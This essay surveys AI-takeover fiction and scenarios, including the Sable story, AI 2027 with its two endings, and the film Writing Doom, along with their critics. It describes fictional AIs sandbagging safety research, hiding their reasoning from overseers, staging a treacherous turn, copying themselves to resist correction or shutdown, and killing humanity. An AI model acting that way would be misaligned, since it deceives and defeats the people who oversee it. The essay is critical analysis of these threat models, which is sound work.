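*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says the story could have skipped Sable's slow spread. Galvanic might simply have told Sable to improve itself, and the story could have jumped from the opening of its first chapter to the contents of its last. That version seemed likely to strike readers as less plausible, even though real technology sometimes arrives that abruptly.

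The authors do treat the two remaining claims as essential, and they argue for both in the first part of the book. One is that nobody knows how to give an AI the goals they intend. The other is that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to get its way. In their experience, people who write hopeful scenarios have to drop one or the other. A later start wouldn't necessarily change the result either. They say in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that extra time helps only if people use it to change course, for instance by making DNA laboratories screen their orders.

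### Gods, Mink and dragons

The first part of the book also has stories, each a few pages long at most. In one parable, gods play a board game in which each sponsors a kind of creature. The god of the early hominids announces that the game is nearly won, and the others can't see why, because hominids have no claws, armour or poison. The redwood god asks which part of this animal produces the rocket fuel. The joke works because readers know that humans reached the Moon. The parable shows how badly an observer can underestimate intelligence by looking for familiar weapons. But the example relies on hindsight, since plenty of other species that must have looked equally unpromising never became powerful.

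Another group of sketches is about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep its users engaged. In the first, a superintelligent Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat. With one small complication, it prefers artificial partners and has no use for people. A larger complication leads it to prefer strings of gibberish that happen to register as engaging chat, and a still larger one leads it to prefer angry partners. Yudkowsky and Soares say elsewhere that ten stories, or a hundred, would have been more convincing than Sable alone. The Mink sketches are the closest they come to this, because they change what the AI wants in each sketch and the people lose every time. Readers are also less likely to mistake Mink for a forecast than Sable.

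Parables can explain a premise but can't show that it is true. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares use them as if they could. The chapter with Mink, which also has an 800-word dialogue between two aliens, contains by their reckoning practically no research on whether present AI systems have alien motives. They also cite the online appendix, where Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to dragons that people try to enslave and argue that it hardly matters how slowly the dragons grow, because once mature they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and his colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. They are right about this, though they are hardly neutral, since they run an AI company and open by remarking that critics expect their work to destroy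 the world.

### A bestseller and its reviewers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh place on the *New York Times* bestseller list for combined print and e-book nonfiction, and eighth in hardcover, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. One commenter noticed how few Amazon reviews it had and wondered what the ranking meant. Another replied that bookshops consider rankings when ordering stock. According to the book's Apple Books page, *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* both named it among the best books of 2025.

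Two of the endorsements came from people who had written stories of this kind. Urban thought it may prove to be "the most important book of our time", and on Penguin's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page Tegmark calls it the "most important book of the decade". Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*, quote Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who found it "clearly written and compelling", and Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on arms control at the White House. None of these four endorsements mentions Sable.

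Reviewers who discussed the story disagreed about it. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who once worked with the authors, called this part "solid" in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He thought Galvanic missed precautions that he could take with a team of ten, but that readers could simply imagine a less responsible company. The book did not persuade him of its thesis, though he would recommend it to lay readers. One commenter on his review found the parables much easier to follow than some of Yudkowsky's earlier dialogues. Collier granted that some of the story sounded plausible but mocked the "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond" near the end. *Book Review*, in the newsletter Transformer, called the parables "often effective" but too smug, and said the "fantasy-novel flourishes" did not suggest competence. Barnett and his colleagues thought the ideas might make interesting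 speculative fiction.

These reviewers mostly knew the debate already, but the book was for people who didn't. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by someone closer to that audience. The reviewer says the argument moved them towards worrying about extinction but "definitely did not convince me".

### Why a better story can be a less likely one

The main objection to all stories of this kind is that they encourage what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim more probable when details are added to it. For example, the claim that a secret AI project will take over the world is easier to picture, and may seem easier to believe, if it adds that the project will first make its first million on Amazon's marketplace and its first billion from cartoons. The detailed claim can't be more probable, because whenever it comes true the simpler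 one does too. Critics have raised the same objection to *AI 2027*.

A reader might divide Sable's story into ten steps, including the success of the new method, the silent alarm, the escape and the pandemic, and give each an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. Every step then seems likely, but the chance of all ten happening is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about one in nine.

| Number of steps | If each is 95% likely | If each is 90% likely | If each is 80% likely |
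|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 1% |

Readers don't notice the probability of the whole story falling, because on each page they judge only whether the next event is believable. Good storytelling makes this worse, because a motive, a place name or the price of an episode makes an event more convincing even though it is one more thing that could turn out differently.

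Yudkowsky and Soares accept all of this. They write that every detail is another chance for the story to be wrong, and that they can't predict the order of future breakthroughs any more than the weather a month from now. They answer that many routes lead to the same disaster. Suppose Sable's exact route and eighty others each have a 1 per cent chance, and no two can happen together. The chance of disaster is then 81 per cent, even though each story is almost certainly false.

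They also point out that a true account of the future would probably sound less believable than theirs. Somebody describing social media and obesity to an audience in 1925 would first have had to change its whole picture of the world. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released a pornographic anime companion and won a contract from the US Department of Defense, while its chatbot was identifying as Adolf Hitler. The authors doubt that readers would have accepted this about Galvanic, and they call the story they chose "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

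### Routes and gates

The reply works for details that have substitutes. If Sable couldn't steal cryptocurrency, it could earn money as Prometheus did, and AI in Context changed how Sable thinks and trains without having to change the outcome. But four steps have no substitute, because every route to the disaster passes through them. Somebody has to build a superintelligence, it has to want something that people can't survive, it has to be able to beat them, and nobody can have stopped it in time. However many routes there are between these steps, the disaster has a 66 per cent chance if each step has a 90 per cent chance given the ones before, and a 24 per cent chance if each has 70 per cent.

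Much of the argument over the book is about whether a given step is necessary for disaster or can be bypassed. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses a reader who put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, reasoning that any one of several differences from the book's account would lower it. The reply there calls this a "conjunction fallacy fallacy", the mistake of thinking that breaking one link in a chain removes most of the danger. That is a mistake if disaster could happen without that link, but if the link is necessary, the reader is right to multiply the probabilities.

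The most serious doubts about Sable concern whether people would get the chance to stop it. In the story the AI goes from manageable to dangerous in one night, so Galvanic never sees a clumsy early attempt at escape. Collier objects that this sudden jump is central to the book but gets only two sentences of explanation in the introduction. If AI improves continuously, people will have more than one try at making it safe. Barnett and his colleagues compare AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which can't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to stay in that intermediate range for a long time. Shlegeris thinks a real company would increase the number of machines in stages, if only for practical reasons, though he doubts this would help an incautious company much.

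Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. The last alternative opening on the website may show what he had in mind. AI improves slowly, takes over more of the economy and often does things that nobody quite asked for, and people find patches and workarounds that mostly hold. Then, on an ordinary Tuesday, the systems pass the point at which they would succeed if they acted together. This version is a better answer to Collier than the Sable story. It would also be much harder to write, because for years the patches work and nobody in the story has a reason to be frightened.

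## AI 2027 and the scenarios that followed it

*AI 2027*, published online on 3 April 2025, is a scenario, with dates, of how an American company might build a superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said they aimed for predictive accuracy, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares warned readers not to take Sable's story as a prediction. *AI 2027* drew far more readers than forecasts usually do, and it started an argument about whether such a document is a forecast or science fiction.

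### How the team wrote it twice

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote his first scenario at an online workshop run by AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast AI. He recalled in an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* on jasmi.news, that participants understood the task in two ways. Some, like him, wrote dated timelines that began in the present. Others invented a character and described a day in her life in 2035, perhaps with an AI husband.

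Kokotajlo expanded his timeline into a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted training runs costing $100 million, American limits on chip exports, and models that reason in writing before they answer. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, also lists the post's mistakes. The chip limits and the first AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy came earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected never came. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022. He left in 2024 after a public dispute and founded the AI Futures Project. He told Sun that dozens of people could have written an equally accurate post but were too busy with their jobs.

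For the sequel, Kokotajlo recruited Eli Lifland, who ranks first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI policy in Washington; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialises in AI hardware; and Jonas Vollmer, an investor. Kokotajlo first said the work took five people more than half a year full-time, but later in the same interview he said it took a whole year. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process.

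When the events of 2027 became too strange to extrapolate, Kokotajlo's team stopped writing and played about 25 war games. In one, the players asked their AIs to design a lie detector that worked. Each country could then question the other's leaders every day about whether they were cheating, which made possible a treaty that nobody would otherwise have trusted. The American president also used the machine on his own officials, found that many were disloyal, and set off a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors until then. In the published scenario, lie detectors are one of several proposed ways to enforce a treaty, and politicians dislike them because they could expose the politicians' own lies.

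More than a hundred people, including congressional staff and think tank researchers, commented on a draft in December 2024. Alexander, who had volunteered, rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging, and the introduction to *AI 2027* credits him with the fun parts.

Some of the details are guesses that the team would not defend. An early draft assumed that SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety, would become law, and the team had to revise the draft when the bill failed. They avoided predicting the 2024 presidential election by publishing after it. In the story the Vice President wins in 2028, but Kokotajlo told Sun they were not confident that JD Vance would run.

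### From a burrito to a vote

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but bungle many other tasks. OpenBrain, an invented company standing in for whichever real one is ahead, decides to concentrate on AI that speeds up AI research, a business strategy that follows Good's argument. Agent-1 helps OpenBrain's staff build Agent-2. China's government gathers its best researchers around a company called DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in under two hours by copying about 4 per cent of its file from each of some 25 servers.

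In AI 2027, Agent-3 arrives in March and no longer has to reason in English. Each piece of a word that a language model writes carries about 17 bits of information. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which might carry over a thousand times as much. This "neuralese" makes Agent-3 much better at its work, but the staff can no longer check its reasoning by reading it. AI 2027 acknowledges that AI might still be thinking in English when it takes over AI research, and that the story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic".

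Agent-4, finished in September, is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks, but rewarded honesty only where somebody could check. AI 2027 compares it to a chief executive who wants profits and obeys regulations only as far as he must. Its job includes designing Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain. It is caught after Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of it and they get better at some safety research, as if the noise were interrupting an effort to do it badly.

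The safety team wants to shut Agent-4 down. Other managers reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is two months behind. A whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide. The reader then chooses between two endings, and in both the committee votes six to four.

If the oversight committee votes to continue, OpenBrain applies some quick fixes and Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the government's trust by being useful. The American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to start an arms race, then negotiate peace and design a joint successor that serves neither country. Poverty ends and the stock market soars. In mid-2030 the successor needs the land people live on, and it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

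If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain shuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so half a million of them have to write to each other in English. Researchers question isolated older copies about their work and get contradictory lies. They shut Agent-4 down, go back to models that reason in English, and eventually build a superintelligence that obeys the committee. People survive and grow rich, but a few executives and officials control the AI. Alexander thought their rule could fairly be called "technofeudalism".

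Unlike Vinge's prologue and the Sable story, *AI 2027* shows the people in charge voting after they have seen a warning and had time to argue about it, and a reader can follow why sensible officials might ignore it. A switch by one member of the majority would tie the vote, and a switch by two would reverse the result.

### A year every week

*AI 2027* uses calendar entries to show progress accelerating, while Vinge's prologue uses shrinking units of time and Gwern's story uses lengthening headings. The second half of 2025 and all of 2026 take up five entries, and 2027 has an entry for every month. Each new model also increases the "progress multiplier," which is how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than its staff would without AI.

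| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Progress multiplier | Time for a year's ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 4 months |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 3 months |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | 5 weeks |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved further | 25 | 2 weeks |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 1 week |

The multiplier covers only algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, and better software doesn't let factories build chips ten times as fast. The multiplier of 10 in June therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times as fast.

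Agent-4's copies also think at about 50 times human speed, so each does nearly a year of thinking in a week. This speed is separate from the multiplier and matches it only by coincidence. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies, which together do almost 300,000 years of thinking a week. This yields only one year of progress, because the copies spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips. Two months still matter so much to the committee because Agent-4 can do about eight years of ordinary research in that time at the pace shown in the table.

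The team also addresses the weak point in Good's argument, that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If ordinary research would reach hard limits after five to ten years, AI that made research 100 times faster would reach them after 18 to 36 days. On this view, diminishing returns limit how far an intelligence explosion goes, but it could still be sudden.

A panel beside the text shows figures that change as the reader scrolls. For the end of 2026, it shows OpenBrain earning $35 billion a year and AI using 2.5 per cent of America's power capacity. The PDF instead has a small chart in the margin at the start of each chapter. Stross's bulletins in *Accelerando* served much the same purpose, but few readers can picture a MIPS per gram, whereas anyone can compare OpenBrain's revenue with a real company's. The panel gives a single number for each month, so it leaves out the uncertainty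 that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe in the text. They warn that the forecast becomes much less certain after 2026, and that the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

AI 2027 best conveys the speed of AI progress in its description of June 2027, which uses few numbers. OpenBrain's researchers go to bed each night and wake to another week of progress. When one of them has an idea, the AIs reply at once with a report on how they tested it three weeks ago and it didn't work. The researchers work in shifts around the clock to keep up, because they know these are the last months in which their work will matter.

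### A President who nods

Those researchers have no names, and neither do the President, the chief executive, the General Secretary or the whistleblower. When China offers a treaty in the race ending, OpenBrain's managers ask the President why he would stop while he is winning, and he nods, one of the few gestures anyone makes. By July 2027 one American in ten considers an AI a close friend, but none of them appears as a character. Kokotajlo had made the same choice at the workshop, when he wrote a timeline and left others to write about the woman with the AI husband.

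Agent-4 comes closest to being a character, because it has desires, a secret and a plan. Writing it raised Campbell's problem again. By the scenario's October 2027, the team is guessing at the strategy of an AI cleverer than any of them, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They went ahead because a story that stopped at "the AI finds a way to win" would lose much of its value. To get round the problem, they have Agent-5 win by ordinary means. It gives good advice, does favours for senators and produces persuasive evidence quickly. The team says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

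The other, hopeful ending is harder to defend. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked why Agent-4, which runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and could presumably read about its own discovery, lets the committee cut its shared memory without resisting. In an AI Futures Project blog post about the reaction to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo calls this a good objection that he had considered before publication. He suggests that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might have acted before it found out. Either is possible, but the ending still depends on a convenient weakness, like those film-makers give their machines when people need to win.

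### Kokotajlo's line between forecast and fiction

Sun asked Kokotajlo how a scenario differs from speculative fiction. He answered that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers are trying to entertain or prove a point, not to represent reality correctly. He and his colleagues chose each event because they thought it was the most likely, and Alexander then made the result entertaining.

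This difference in how the writers worked is real, but readers can't see it in the text, since someone who picks the likeliest next event and someone who picks the most frightening one may both write that China steals the software. The distinction also fits the race ending better than the slowdown, which is closer to fiction by Kokotajlo's own test. The team wrote the race ending first, by following what seemed most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome, and found it harder because it had to start from a bad position.

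Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading the scenario as both a forecast and speculative fiction that grew out of the culture of AI companies. The reviewer also expects fast progress, but thought the text read like a "backwards rationalisation" of how a singularity could happen. Sun collected other complaints. Some critics argued that the authors used their credentials to make doom seem inevitable and obscured how much people can still decide. Another thought that forecasts of this kind pass off advocacy as evidence. A LessWrong writer who posts as titotal argued that errors in the underlying model made the scenario's air of certainty dangerous. Critics had also compared the scenario to Kim Stanley Robinson's climate novel *The Ministry for the Future*, intending this as a criticism. Sun, who doubts many of the predictions herself, replied that the novel was awesome and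 that she was glad it existed.

In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland answer the charge of advocacy in advance. They acknowledge that people sometimes present a recommendation as a prediction in the hope of making it come true, but say they are "emphatically" not doing this, because they hope the events never happen. This addresses suspicion about their motives more directly than the complaint that readers may come away feeling helpless.

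Kokotajlo largely agreed with his critics about false certainty. He told Sun that the chance of exactly this story happening is extremely small and that every added claim lowers it. Critics raised the same objection to Sable. He proposed writing more scenarios, so that people see a tree of possibilities with many branches. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague account is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to work with. He said the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed.

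Kokotajlo was most troubled by the idea that AI companies would use the scenario to raise money. He expected them to include it in their pitches to investors and to cite the race with China as a reason for cutting corners on safety. He said this kept him up at night a bit, but argued that the companies would find some other justification if the scenario didn't exist, and that the public needs to know where the technology is heading. He compared the situation to a bus driving towards a cliff, where he said it would be silly to keep quiet in case the driver speeds up.

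### The year in the title

The date is a less obvious problem. The team set the story in 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year for the intelligence explosion, but most of them put their median, the date by which they thought it as likely as not to have happened, somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. Alexander explained that they kept 2027 partly because it would have been annoying to change, and suggested thinking of the scenario as faster than about 80 per cent of the possibilities.

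A story built from the likeliest events will tend to underestimate how long AI will take to develop, as the AI Futures Project explains in its reply to an alternative scenario. If a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each had a 30 per cent chance of happening and would each delay AI, the story would include none of them because each is unlikely. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, so at least one delay is more likely than not.

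The team has since acknowledged in notes on the website that it doesn't know when such AI will arrive, but people repeat the year in the title. A note from July 2025 moves the median forecast for an AI that can replace the best programmers to a year and a half later.

### What 200,000 programmers are worth

The most useful criticism is about the March 2027 row of the table. OpenBrain then has 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The rest of the scenario depends on how much this workforce speeds up research.

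A reviewer in Inference Magazine expected a much smaller speed-up than the team assumes, between 20 per cent and threefold. The reviewer argued that AI researchers are short of computers to run experiments on, not code. They need the experiments because a change that helps a small model may harm a large one, and they can't tell without trying it. The reviewer had heard that a new design may need tests at 10 or 12 increasing sizes, each lasting days or even weeks. If one idea needs ten consecutive tests of three days each, testing it takes a month, the time in which Agent-4 is supposed to deliver four years of progress. Researchers can test many ideas at once, but only if they have enough chips.

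The reviewer poses this as a choice between two companies, each with a thousand human researchers. The first has 200,000 automated programmers and 5 million chips for experiments, and the second has 33,300 automated programmers and 6 million chips. The reviewer would bet on the second.

Steve Newman made a related objection based on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a computer gains when only part of its work speeds up. If 5 per cent of a job can't go any faster, speeding up the rest can make the whole job at most 20 times faster. The team estimates that people alone would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence and has AI do it in about one, so almost all of the work would have to speed up.

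The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that once AI is better than the best researchers at every part of the job, no human task remains to slow it down, so computing power is the only serious bottleneck. He estimated that the best employee of an AI company gets perhaps ten times as much out of the same computers as an average one. If an AI's lead in ability over the best employee were twice the best employee's lead over the average one, it would then get a hundred times as much out of them as the best employee does. This estimate extends a trend among people to abilities well beyond any person's, and Greenblatt granted that such a naive extrapolation looks aggressive. The disagreement is about whether good judgement can stand in for most experiments. The later rows of the table are far too fast unless it can.

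A third objection is to the forecast's mathematics. Peter Johnson complained that one of the team's models would predict human-level AI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". The model allows each doubling of ability to take less time than the last, and such a series ends on a fixed date whatever the starting ability. The team admitted that it had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way" that doesn't work for arbitrary starting points. It still thought the doublings were getting shorter, and said it had relied more on a second model with less of this problem.

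Inference Magazine also disputed the scenario's politics. In the race ending, the committee is "jubilant" at the prospect of a decisive victory over China. The reviewer argued that everyone in the room would be frightened, because great powers fear anything that might undermine nuclear deterrence. This seems to describe correctly how governments have handled nuclear weapons. The team might answer that its committee includes several technology executives, who have no experience handling them.

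### About 65 per cent

*AI 2027* gives dates for its predictions, so anyone can check them. The team graded its own forecast for 2025 and estimated that actual progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the story, though its later estimates were higher. For example, the team expected that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, and 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. By August the best reported scores were about 60 and 75 per cent.

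At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the 32 months from publication to December 2027 would take about 49, and superintelligence would arrive in the spring of 2029. This estimate is rough because the scenario depends on a feedback loop that hardly starts before 2027. The team described its forecast up to the end of 2026 as mostly extending straight lines. A good grade for 2025 therefore shows that those extrapolations were roughly right, but it is weak evidence that the explosion will follow.

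People who grade their own work can choose generous measures, though a mark of 65 isn't evidence that they did. Kokotajlo expected a messier assessment in 2027, when critics who had never published a forecast would point out everything he got wrong.

### Visitors, a Vice President and fifteen entries

*Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a podcast episode released twelve days after AI 2027 was published, said the report had already received a good deal of attention. Within weeks, almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, though these counts don't show how many people reached either ending. A bar in San Francisco played a version of the website with a dancing anime girl in front of the panel of figures. Rodriguez and Cox wrote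 a year later that millions had read AI 2027. By then the charity 80,000 Hours had also made a film of it.

The best-known reader of *AI 2027* is Vice President JD Vance. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had earlier had Kokotajlo on his podcast, in an interview, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI were getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if America paused, China might not, and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

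This is firm evidence that the scenario reached the White House, but poor evidence that it changed anything there. One critic took Vance's answer as proof that the authors had failed, since he seemed to have read the scenario as a thriller about beating China. A defender replied that American officials had thought in terms of beating China for a decade, and that it was remarkable for a Vice President not to dismiss a pause outright. The text supports both readings. Fear of DeepCent is the committee's main reason for continuing, and in the race ending that decision kills everyone in both countries. Nobody can tell which part Vance remembered without knowing what he would have said before he read it.

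The team invited sceptics to bet and soon confirmed two wagers. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI will not match the best human programmers by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* will prove less accurate than "What 2026 Looks Like" when judges compare them in April 2028. He pays $800 if he loses and receives $100 if he wins, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 89 per cent sure of winning. Most other offers were about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, and the team didn't want to keep making the same bet. Although the sums are small, a bet commits a critic to a date, unlike a review.

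The team had most hoped that others would write their own scenarios, and offered thousands of dollars in prizes. About 15 people entered, and Kokotajlo thought most of the entries were poor. In one, life is normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre. In another, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global government. He marked both down for plausibility. He most wanted entries from people at AI companies who think things will go well, and asked them to explain who will control the AI and how they will make it safe. In the interview he said he was disappointed by a new post by Sam Altman, which gave dates but left out those explanations.

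Scenarios seem much easier to read than to write, given the million visits and 15 entries. Kokotajlo also ran workshops where people had three hours to write one and then taped the results to a wall, ordered from the fastest future to the slowest. Two people who have done this can find the exact month when their predictions diverge, whereas most arguments about AI don't locate the disagreement so precisely.

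### A dip, a plan and Caroline

Later scenarios had other aims. Citrini Research, which writes for investors, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", and share prices dipped afterwards. If the scenario caused the dip, it had a more measurable effect than anything else in this genre. But share prices fall on many days, and this dip may have had several causes. Even if the scenario did move prices, that wouldn't show that investors had come to expect a crisis in 2028, because traders who think a story is nonsense may still sell if they expect more nervous people to do so.

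Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, this time as a recommendation. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, America and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and each can verify that the other is complying. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people work out how to align it, spread its power widely and keep the process reversible. Change would still be fast, because the rate of economic growth would roughly double every year. Starting from 3 per cent, five doublings would bring growth to 96 per cent a year, nearly enough to double the size of the economy annually.

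*Plan A* does not claim that governments will follow its plan, and they probably won't, so readers have to judge it by whether the plan would work if governments tried it. A story is a weak test of that, because its writers decide whether the inspectors find the hidden data centre. Kokotajlo had warned Sun about fiction written to prove a point, and a story meant to show that a policy would succeed comes close to that. *Plan A* does answer the complaint that *AI 2027* left readers with nothing to do.

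*Europe 2031* opens with a frightened woman named Caroline, and members of the European Parliament have read about her. She may not explain their interest, since *AI 2027* reached a Vice President without any named characters. *Europe 2031* also had the advantage of being about Europe, which gave European politicians an obvious reason to read it. In *AI 2027*, European leaders mostly hold summits and complain that they were not informed.

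A character might still change what readers take away. Vance talked about the race between two countries, which are the closest *AI 2027* comes to a hero and a villain. A politician who reads about Caroline first may start by thinking about voters like her. Testing this would require giving one group of politicians the scenario with Caroline and another group the same scenario without her, then asking both what they would do.

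## Writing Doom and the AI 2027 video

*AI 2027* has no named characters, but in a video version a presenter, Aric Floyd, retells the scenario to camera. The charity 80,000 Hours, which advises people on their careers, released the video in July 2025, and it has had more than 10 million views. In October 2024 the British film-maker Suzy Shepherd released *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute comedy drama about television writers who have to make a superintelligence their villain. Both films are free on YouTube. Floyd mostly tells a story, stopping now and then to explain it, while Shepherd's characters spend almost the whole film arguing.

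### Season six needs a villain

The writers in *Writing Doom* work on a serious political drama about the British intelligence services. The executives want the villain of season six to be an artificial superintelligence (ASI). Jerry, the head writer, is unimpressed by both the idea and Max, a doctoral student in machine learning who got into the room because fans of his fan fiction signed a petition. The others are Gail, a technology consultant; Anders, who studied international relations; and Mimi, who joined last season.

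Shepherd's characters try to write the story that Campbell said was impossible, and they discover why he thought so. This lets Shepherd avoid showing the machine on screen.

The writers' first ideas are chatbots that destroy jobs, biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. Max objects that none of these is a superintelligence. If it were, the villain would be the intelligence itself and not whoever was using it. The writers agree that a superintelligence wouldn't work as a villain, but Jerry thinks it would be too easy to defeat, while Max thinks it would be impossible to defeat.

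Jerry says a machine can't want anything. Gail replies that saying our genes want us to survive is only shorthand, but genes do act on the world in ways that achieve this. The writers then look for a harmless goal, such as winning at chess. Max explains that training a chess program really means telling it to maximize its probability of winning. A program with enough general intelligence might do that by seizing the world's computers and electricity to study more chess, and millions would starve when supply chains failed. When asked how much chess there is to learn, Max says chess has more board positions than the universe has atoms. This is wrong, as the usual estimates are about 10⁴⁵ positions and 10⁸⁰ atoms, though the number of possible games is larger than either. The error doesn't affect his argument, because 10⁴⁵ positions would still keep every computer on Earth busy.

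Better goals can go wrong too. A machine told to cure cancer might also take all the computers. A machine told to increase happiness, which a writer defines as dopamine, might cage a trillion rats and feed them heroin.

Jerry says that something so clever would surely know what people meant. The reply is that people know sex evolved to be enjoyable because it led to reproduction, and they invented condoms anyway. A machine could likewise understand its makers' intentions perfectly without having the goal of carrying them out.

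Jerry then suggests watching the machine and switching it off when it starts stealing electricity. Max asks him to imagine a five-year-old who inherits a company worth billions and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can try the candidates out, but they all know they are being watched, and a crook will behave well until he controls the company. The crook would also let the child eat ice cream for dinner every night and an honest adult would not, so the child is more likely to choose the crook. An AI could likewise behave well until it had enough power, and researchers call the moment when it stops pretending a "treacherous turn".

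The comparison is effective because it shows how testing could favour the wrong candidate, but it leaves out any help the child might have. Developers can run thousands of copies of a model in different conditions and try to look inside it, though Max says elsewhere in the film that researchers know "ridiculously little" about what happens inside models.

Jerry next tries a plot he knows how to write, in which rival countries each own a doomsday weapon and the heroes stop anyone from using one. The show used this plot in season three, with engineered pandemics. Max says a superintelligence could cause disaster even if nobody used it, because it could talk its guards into releasing it, as Einstein eventually would if Neanderthals had locked him up. Gail objects more simply that nobody would lock it up in the first place. Companies already connect their models to the internet because that makes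 them useful. Her scenario is easier to believe, since it doesn't require superhuman persuasion.

### Team Human loses

The writers have a game for finding plots, in which one team suggests moves for the heroes and the other suggests countermoves. Gail and Anders play the machine. Jerry assigns the sides so that people have to argue for what they don't believe.

In the first plot, the heroes apologise to the machine for giving it a bad goal and ask to change its code. "The ASI says no," says Anders. A teammate protests and is told that people don't want to change what they want. Gandhi, for example, wouldn't take a pill that would make him want to kill. One of the writers compares this to music. Human hearing may have developed its sense of harmony to detect running water or birdsong, with guitar riffs as a side effect. If genes could ask people to give up music because it was never the plan,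 people would refuse.

In the second plot, the heroes try to change the code by force. But the machine has already copied itself onto a million hard drives, and Team Human doesn't know what goal to write in place of the old one. In the third, the heroes cut off the electricity, first locally and then everywhere. But somebody would have to persuade the whole world to switch off its power at the same moment to defeat an enemy that nobody can see.

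Team Human complains that the other side keeps winning by saying it is smart, and demands to know how the machine would actually kill everyone. Max doesn't know, so he uses the familiar comparison with a chess program. He can't predict Stockfish's moves, but he knows he will lose to it.

The chess comparison is weaker than Max suggests. In chess, both players start with the same pieces, whereas a new superintelligence would own no factories, power stations or armies. Even Stockfish would lose to an ordinary club player if it started with only a king and three pawns. Max needs the example of the five-year-old's company to complete the argument, because a machine that people trusted could acquire such resources before any conflict began.

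One writer then says that stories have trained people to think every fight is winnable, and that in real life people sometimes lose. Another suggests giving the machine an off switch and having the heroes throw something into a volcano. Jerry refuses to write that and calls the producers, who tell him to "drop the super" and do an ordinary AI story. The writers decide to set the season in the present, when the heroes can still try to stop the arms race.

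Each failed plot rules out an escape that viewers might have thought of themselves, and the character who proposes it usually wants it to work. Most people dislike being told that their objection is naive, but here Jerry is told instead. The method also gives Shepherd a lot of control, since Jerry can raise only the objections she wrote for him.

### "Maybe we can just turn it off"

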